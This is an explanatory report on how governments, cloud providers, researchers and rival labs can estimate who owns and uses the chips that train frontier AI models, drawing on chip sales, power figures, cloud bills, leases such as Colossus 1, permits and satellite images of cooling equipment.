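# Owned, rented and pooled compute: who can see who trains frontier AI models

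## What has to be seen, and the three ways of obtaining compute

Compute is the capacity of computers to carry out calculations. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word also means the amount of calculation a task takes. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, is among the heaviest tasks and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer can buy these chips, rent them from a cloud company, or use the internet to pool chips from many scattered owners.

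Governments, competitors, researchers and journalists want to know who is training frontier models, but developers often keep the details to themselves. However, the people who make, house, power and pay for the chips keep records or put up buildings that others can find. How much an outsider can learn depends a good deal on how the developer got its chips.

### What happens in a training run

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start out random. Training software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the words that followed, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts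 tasks and the software adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely.

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, matching one such run would take about 400 million years.

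Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that the field still uses as a unit of measurement, does several hundred trillion of these operations a second in practice. A single H100 would need some 40,000 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so developers split the work across many chips. Chips that have processed different parts of a batch must combine their results into one set of new parameters before they continue. The model is also too big for one chip. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of chips therefore hold one copy of the model between them and constantly exchange intermediate results, over links that run at 900 gigabytes per second on the H100. On slow links the chips would spend much of their time waiting, which is why frontier developers have packed them into a few very large buildings. Pooled compute depends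 on low-communication training methods, which loosen that constraint by having groups of chips exchange results rarely.

Training for longer can only partly make up for having fewer chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. But it estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them.

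### The case for watching chips

Tim Hwang pointed to compute as a means of governing AI in 2018, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for it. The paper compares compute with the other inputs to an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, and the same is true of the finished model. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track it. Chips are physical objects, and a cluster large enough for frontier training takes up buildings the size of several football fields and draws megawatts of power, so people can find it. They can also calculate its computing capacity, because the chips have published speeds. Few firms make these chips. When the paper was written, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced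 the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre GPUs, the main type of chip used for AI.

They also list excludability, meaning that whoever holds a chip can cut other people off from it. This matters mostly for enforcing rules, but it also helps investigators, because the person or company that grants access to a chip can tell them who has been using it.

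Parts of this case are out of date. Large cloud companies now install chips of their own, so an observer faces a less concentrated market for chip design than before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up over half of the computing capacity of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at the end of 2025. A count of Nvidia's sales would have missed these chips.

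Sastry and colleagues also name limits unrelated to market share. An owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though at extra cost. Finding the building does not reveal which models run in it. Training spread over many sites could weaken the whole approach. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add the case of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of what a frontier model now takes. Watching large clusters will not catch a small specialised model, however dangerous. Monitoring also carries risks, since records of who computes what contain trade secrets and sometimes personal data, and a regulator that collects them becomes a target for spies.

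### Owned, rented and pooled compute

Owned compute is chips that the developer or its parent company holds. Rented compute is chips that the developer leases from a compute provider, which is any company that rents out computing capacity. The provider may be a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the largest data centre owners. Four of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) rent out chips on a large scale, while the fifth, Meta, has no large cloud business. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out mainly AI chips. Pooled compute is chips that belong to many independent owners, who connect them over the internet to work on one job.

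An owner can train a model without telling any outside company how it is using its chips. A renter cannot hide everything from its provider, because the provider holds the contract, sends the bill and runs the machines. In a pool, many people each know about a small piece of the work, and perhaps only the organiser knows about all of it.

Owning and renting compute are both common at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of companies with very large stocks of chips. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues still treated frontier training on scattered hardware as a future possibility.

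Many real cases sit across these lines. A laboratory inside a parent company has owned compute, but the parent does not give it everything. Google's chips also serve its search and advertising businesses, and Google rents some of them to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own laboratory. Someone who knew exactly how many chips Google had would still not know how many DeepMind could use, and Epoch AI's range for DeepMind at the end of 2025 accordingly runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent expresses any stock of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same peak speed.)

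When a provider builds a site for one tenant, a satellite photograph can reveal nearly as much about the tenant as it would if the tenant owned the site. Amazon owns the chips at its Indiana campus, part of its Project Rainier programme, so Anthropic rents the compute it uses there. Yet Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or predominant user of the campus's roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips. Compute can also change from owned to rented without the building looking any different from above. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, built data centres for its own models and then began renting part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google.

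Two other situations cause confusion. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI may have no power to reassign, so it is debatable whether to count those chips as OpenAI's compute. Some developers may also train across several data centres joined by fibre-optic cable. This training is distributed, but if one company controls all the sites, the compute is still owned or rented rather than pooled, and the same one or two parties know about it.

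### Five questions and four kinds of observer

"Visibility", the word that Sastry and colleagues use for understanding who develops and uses AI and how, bundles together five questions:

1. Does the capacity exist?
2. Who owns it?
3. Who uses it?
4. For what workload?
5. What capability results?

Different evidence is often needed to establish that a data centre exists, who owns it and who uses it. Building permits and satellite images can show that it exists and roughly how much power it takes. Company accounts help to identify the owner. Who uses it is harder to establish because it depends on private contracts, and outsiders often have to infer the answer from leaked spending figures or a company's remarks about its power supply.

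Outside evidence about the workload is very thin. The same cluster can train a model, run experiments or carry out inference (answering users' requests with a finished model) without any change to the building. Large developers do all three. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6%. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the estimated share is a minority in each case. An observer who learns that a laboratory has a million chips should therefore not assume that all of them are training its next model.

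Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on capability tests, but the link is loose. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run that Epoch AI has on record, yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. When Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

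Governments, compute providers and the public all try to answer these questions. Governments can order companies to report, and they have satellites and intelligence services. Compute providers have direct knowledge of their own customers. Heim and colleagues write that an operator can see the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the volume of internet traffic, among other things, without looking at the customer's data. The public, including research institutes and the press, works from filings, permits, photographs and leaks.

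Rival laboratories are the fourth. They rent from some of the same providers and know what a given amount of compute costs. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of what OpenAI claimed for itself. Epoch AI bases its own estimate for Anthropic on that figure, with a wide margin, because OpenAI may be biased and because reported spending suggests a bigger gap. Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Late growth, cheaper chips or a bad estimate could explain the difference.

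### The reference run

The reference run, used here to compare what each observer could notice, is a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is the estimated size of Grok 4, and five times the 10^26 threshold that some legal reporting duties use. A run of this size was exceptional in 2025. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February of that year, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Larger unpublished runs very probably exist by now, but everything below scales in proportion to the size of the run.

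The number of chips follows from a short formula:

chip-days = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400 seconds)

An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's specification sheet gives 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that training rarely uses, and using it here would halve the estimated number of chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable value for a well-run cluster. At that rate, one H100 does about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the reference run takes about 14.6 million chip-days, or about 163,000 H100s running for 90 days.

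By Epoch AI's figures, each chip uses about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network equipment, so the cluster uses 236 megawatts. Cooling and power conversion raise the total to about 283 megawatts, based on the factor of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for the site where xAI trained Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour, the 351 million chip-hours cost about $0.7 billion.

The formula can be checked against Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, noticeably less than the formula gives for the same number of operations. Epoch's estimates of operations and chip-hours together imply that the chips averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak. Perhaps xAI did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or perhaps one of the estimates is off, since both rest largely on vague public statements by the company. Errors of about a third are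 normal in such estimates.

The assumptions can change the result by more than that. At 20% utilisation, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers' export-version chips, the run needs 325,000 H100s. If the developer stretches the run to nine months, it needs 54,000, drawing about 79 megawatts. An observer looking only at a company's total capacity might not notice the run, since the reference run would have occupied less than a tenth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

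Newer chips make the physical footprint much smaller. The table varies the chip and the arithmetic precision while keeping the 90 days and 40% utilisation fixed. The GB200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H100, and Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.

| Chip | Arithmetic | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 163,000 | 236 MW |
| H100 | 8-bit | 81,000 | 118 MW |
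| GB200 | 16-bit | 64,000 | 134 MW |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 32,000 | 67 MW |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 40,000 | 100 MW |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 9,200 | 23 MW |

The Rubin rows are based on Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips, so their power figures are not strictly comparable with the others. The 8-bit rows are probably too optimistic, because it is harder to supply chips with data fast enough when they calculate faster. Even so, a run that would have filled one of the world's larger AI data centres in 2024 may now take up only a small part of one.

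The cost has not fallen in the same way. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes its $2.74 from an October index of actual rentals and compares it with a median advertised price of $3.53, so the reference run on H100s would now cost nearer $1 billion than $0.7 billion. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a late November price of $9.52 an hour for the B200, a Blackwell chip close in speed to the GB200. Renting 64,000 of them for 90 days at that rate would cost about $1.3 billion. The price series use different methods, and a large customer with a long contract pays less than either. Still, an observer tracking spending has as much to find as before, even though there are fewer chips and megawatts to count.

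## Working out who owns the chips and who uses them

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so outsiders estimate ownership by dividing chipmakers' sales among the buyers. They estimate a developer's chip use from its electricity supply, its cloud bill, or a guess at its share of its parent company's chips. Epoch AI publishes both kinds of estimates along with its methods, and most of the figures below come from Epoch.

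### Dividing up the chipmakers' sales

Epoch AI first makes a rough estimate of how many chips exist by dividing chipmakers' published revenue by typical prices reported by analysts and the press. Working out who bought the chips is harder. Most of the world's AI compute consists of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia doesn't publish a customer list, but it does tell investors how much of its revenue comes from its largest buyers. In the first half of 2025 it attributed about half of its data centre revenue to large cloud providers, by which Epoch AI thinks it meant Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it attributed slightly over half to its top five customers, a group that also included Meta.

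These disclosures give the group's total but not each company's share, so Epoch AI uses estimates from financial analysts. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue up to January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent, Alphabet, for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Both sets of estimates put Microsoft far ahead, followed by Meta, Amazon and Google.

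Capital spending provides a check on estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips. If Meta had kept its 11% share of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, the chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget while Meta was expanding its AI work fast. That seemed wrong to Epoch AI, so it raised its estimate to about 13%. The check works for Meta and Microsoft because both rely mainly on Nvidia. It's much less useful for Amazon, which also builds warehouses, or for Google, which spends heavily on data centres for its own chips.

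Epoch AI assigns all TPUs, the chips Google designs, to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. This makes ownership easy to determine for these chips, but estimates of how many there are can be very wrong. Epoch AI once estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on what it knew about Amazon's Project Rainier. In March 2026 it switched to figures that Amazon had disclosed, and its estimate fell to 1.4 million.

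Epoch AI's current data put the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier version of the calculation showed a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the modest rise is better established than the exact level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of them from TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

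Counts of owned chips can include chips that aren't running yet. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start work for months. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also from Epoch AI, puts the number running at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two.

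Legal ownership can also differ from what the estimates show. Outside investors or data centre builders own part of some sites, including some of xAI's, but Epoch AI credits the whole site to the technology company. It also warns that overlapping error ranges don't necessarily mean the companies' ranking is uncertain. If it has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, its figures for all of Nvidia's customers are too high, but their order may well stay the same.

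### From owners to users

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The fourth column below divides the top of each estimate's range by the bottom to show how uncertain the estimate is.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
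| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | Two well-documented sites |

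The ranges are widest for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, although their parents' chip stocks are fairly well known. The trouble is in the next step. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and estimates that 69% were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. But business customers use DeepMind's Gemini models through Google Cloud, so some of that half counts as DeepMind's too. Epoch AI's central guesses are that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

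(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

Applying this to 3.4 million gives roughly 1.6 million. The result depends heavily on the two guesses, and Epoch AI's own range for the first is 20% to 61%. Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because adding the chips used to answer consumers' questions could leave no room for Google's other internal uses. Alphabet also reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. This is about 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development, but Alphabet doesn't say how much of it paid for chips.

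Meta also divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, and it does not publish the split. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the laboratory gets 52% of the chips in operation, with a range of 33% to 81%. The estimate is based partly on offhand remarks that analysts made on a podcast.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is also part of a larger company, but its range is the narrowest in the table. A parent company makes the estimate harder only if it has other uses for its chips. SpaceX had nearly all its AI chips at two sites near Memphis, and Epoch AI could assume that the laboratory had both to itself until 2026. (Epoch AI gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 in its documentation.)

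The rows aren't perfectly comparable. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers, so Epoch AI includes that compute, which is roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft, so Epoch AI leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. Most AI compute was therefore used by others, for work such as recommendation systems, image and video models, and smaller developers' language models. This means that the user of a large cluster of AI chips may not be a frontier laboratory.

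The September table is still Epoch AI's latest breakdown by developer, but it describes the situation a year ago, and much has changed since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter, about half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025.

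### OpenAI's compute, calculated two ways

OpenAI is the easiest to check because it has disclosed its power capacity and the press has reported its cloud bills. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

To turn gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rented Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after allowing for installation time. By late 2025 this meant about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every newer Blackwell chip. With its share of the servers and other equipment, an H100 uses 1,453 watts. A GB200, the typical Blackwell chip, uses 2,090 watts and is worth 2.53 H100s. The mix therefore works out as follows:

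(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W) ≈ 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt

Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model also includes some older, less efficient chips and allows for errors in OpenAI's figure, which brings the median to 1.74 million. The biggest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment, which Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely. If it also includes cooling and power conversion, the estimate falls to just over 1 million.

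The second method starts with money. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, while the power figure describes the end of the year, when OpenAI was renting far more than it had in January. If its spending rose smoothly, it was paying at a rate of about $24 billion a year by December. Epoch AI converts the spending rate into chips at the rental prices of the time and gets a median of 1.64 million. This implies a price of about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour:

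$24.4 billion ÷ (1.64 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.70

Dividing the full-year bill by the same price gives 1.1 million, which is an average for the year and too low for December.

The two medians are within 6% of each other. This supports Epoch AI's reading of the power figure, because power figures and bills tend to be wrong for different reasons. If the 1.9 gigawatts had included cooling, or buildings that weren't yet working, the chip estimate from the bill should have been much lower than the one from power.

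The total is less certain than the 6% gap between the two estimates suggests. The 90% ranges run from 1.25 to 2.19 million for the power method and from 1.14 to 2.41 million for the bill, so some of the closeness is luck. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about a third. The methods also aren't completely independent, since both depend on assumptions about which chips OpenAI rented.

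The agreement also doesn't show how OpenAI used the chips, because both methods measure the capacity available to it, including any that stood idle. Based on other reports, Epoch AI believes that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. The power method's range is 0.93 million H100s wide, so five reference runs of 163,000 H100s each could fit within the margin of error at once, or nine in DeepMind's case.

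In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI considers it very likely that Nvidia meant OpenAI. If so, the remark confirms that OpenAI is a very large user, but Nvidia gave no figure.

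### The rental market

A few companies dominate cloud computing. Synergy Research Group estimated that in mid-2025 Amazon had about 30% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those shares include ordinary servers and storage as well as AI chips. Epoch AI thinks the same three companies almost certainly rent out the most AI chips too, but it gives no shares for that market. Oracle also uses its AI chips mainly for its cloud business.

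The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in the British cloud market wasn't working well. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. An investigator could therefore cover most of the market by looking at a short list of companies. The CMA also reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not taken control of it. This supports treating OpenAI as a tenant of Microsoft rather than as a laboratory inside it.

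Unlike the typical customer in the CMA's findings, frontier developers add providers as they grow. In May 2026 Anthropic listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon, 5 gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, and $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. It also had a $50 billion plan with Fluidstack, a much smaller infrastructure company. Asking only one provider about Anthropic would therefore miss much of its compute.

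Neoclouds often have only a few large customers, which makes their accounts unusually informative. CoreWeave earned about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It reported that one customer accounted for 45% of this, another for 20%, and no other for more than 10%. Epoch AI identifies the two largest as Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave that was to start in 2026, but since its share was no more than 10%, it was paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's full rate. Most of the contracted capacity was therefore probably not yet in use.

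Microsoft's 45% may partly reflect use by other companies, because Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents some of them out to its own customers. CoreWeave's accounts show which company pays CoreWeave, but the company using the chips may be one or two contracts removed from CoreWeave.

The largest deals are harder to find in suppliers' accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that Anthropic's two biggest contracts, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only within much larger totals. Smaller suppliers are more likely to name Anthropic, since one contract matters more to them. An investigator who adds up only the named contracts will therefore miss most of the compute.

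Anthropic's S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States, filled part of this gap in October 2026. An S-1 sets out a company's finances and major commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took the figure in the title from the filing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had earlier reported a total of up to $750 billion from a draft, including as much as $150 billion still under negotiation. Parekh's breakdown listed $111 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft and up to $86 billion for two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda. Because the two totals differ so much, they need to be checked against the filing before anyone uses them to estimate numbers of chips.

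The filing also shows why capital spending, which helps in estimating Meta's compute, is almost useless for a developer that rents. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

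Large rental contracts typically last five years, according to SemiAnalysis, and some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20. Long contracts help investigators because a rental relationship found this year will probably still exist next year. But they don't guarantee that the tenant will need all the capacity. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own obligations remain. If demand fell, Anthropic would have strong reasons to renegotiate or to let other companies use the chips.

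The division between owners and renters is also changing. Meta, which has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, has agreed to rent from Google, CoreWeave, Nebius and reportedly Oracle. Forlini reports that Anthropic, by contrast, plans to set up its own data centres, and Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing connected with its American building programme. Parekh's breakdown also includes more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom. If Anthropic buys those chips outright, assigning every TPU to Google will no longer be correct, and Epoch AI has said it will revisit that rule.

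### Colossus 1, before and after May 2026

xAI opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in September 2024 with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation. By the end of 2025 the site had about 230,000 chips, worth 276,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumed that xAI used all of them. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could complete the reference run in about 53 days.

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that within the month it would use all of the site's capacity, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX remained the owner, but the user changed from one frontier developer to a direct competitor. The deal covered existing chips in an existing building, so it required no new grid connection and no construction that a satellite could photograph.

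Outsiders learned the terms because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and had to file its own S-1. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into use. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The reference run also lasts 90 days, so the user of the site could change again in the time it takes to train one model.

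The agreement also covers part of Colossus 2, the newer site nearby, where SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model. Elon Musk said in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that SpaceXAI had already moved its training there before he leased out Colossus 1. At least two companies therefore use Colossus 2.

Most of what is known about Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 comes from Anthropic. The company said the capacity would directly benefit paying Claude subscribers, which suggests the chips are used for inference, though they can also train models.

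Databases need start and end dates for each user of a data centre, because they can get the history wrong even when they have the current user right. In its list of the largest data centres over time, Epoch AI names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in the entries for September 2024 and February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic leased it. The label evidently describes the current tenant. Anyone who took it literally would conclude that Anthropic was using the world's largest AI data centre in 2024 and that xAI had trained its models somewhere else.

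The lease also shows that spending data can mislead. At the $1.70 an hour implied by OpenAI's bill in 2025, $1.25 billion a month would rent about 1 million H100-equivalents. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a revised SpaceX filing that puts the actual number at about 325,000 chips. If the 95,000 or so that aren't at Colossus 1 are Blackwells, the total is a little over 500,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what the payment suggests. Epoch AI notes that rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 and that Anthropic may be paying a large premium for capacity it could use immediately.

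## Observing a developer that owns its data centres

Outsiders learned who was using Colossus 1 from a contract that SpaceX had to disclose. A developer that trains on its own chips needs no such contract, so an investigator has to start with the buildings and the paperwork the company files to build them.

### Finding the site

An observer starts with chip purchases, because they show how many chips there are to find. If sales estimates indicate that Google or Meta has millions of H100-equivalents, those chips must be in buildings somewhere. Purchases also help narrow down which type of chip a site holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping large AI data centres allows three months between sale and installation. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a Google site opened in early 2026 holds sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, and that a Microsoft site opened by mid-2025 holds Nvidia B200s.

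Most sites become known through news reports, company announcements or social media. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, but did not give their exact location. Researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and identified some large buildings as Amazon's because they matched the company's buildings in Indiana. The search is much harder without such a tip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

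In the United States a data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. The permit application lists each generator and its capacity. Companies often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the total capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because some of the largest sites now have far less backup than they would need at full load. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Tax agreements with local governments sometimes provide details that are missing from the applications. But local governments differ in what they publish online, and companies change their plans after filing.

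A permit also shows only what a company may install. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. The company removed some after public complaints. By October 2025, when it had approval for 15 permanent turbines, the Federation of American Scientists could count 12.

Grid connections provide a separate estimate of a data centre's power. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking an existing 8-megawatt substation beside Colossus 1 and a planned 150-megawatt one. A third substation, about the same size as the planned one, appeared later. This suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility confirmed that xAI had requested that amount. Regional grid operators also announce large new loads. A developer that generates its own power deals less with the utility, but its turbines need an air permit.

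Satellite images are much more useful once the address is known. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Epoch AI needs commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on cooling equipment. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of generators along its walls, and a substation nearby.

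Company filings and statements can give details that photographs can't, especially the number of chips. Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave both the power capacity and the number of chips in its 2024 impact report. Press releases need more careful checking. Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. A photograph taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then postponed the initial phase to December 2026.

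### Turning cooling into a chip count

Almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the size of the cooling plant gives a rough idea of how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units, measures their fans, and estimates the capacity of each from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

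IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. To get a site's total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for most others. This overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which standard industry factors (three gallons a minute for each ton of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton) convert to nearly the same figure:

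144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The model fits other sites less closely. Going by product specifications, a unit's real capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it, though Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site the size of the reference run's H100 cluster, estimated at 236 megawatts, that range is 169 to 330 megawatts.

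Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The step from power to chips is another division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

Here the type of chip matters more than the error in the power estimate. At the power figures used for the reference run, 236 megawatts would supply about 162,000 H100s. The same power would supply about 113,000 GB200s, which have the computing capacity of 286,000 H100s. A wrong guess about the chip generation can therefore change the estimate of computing capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

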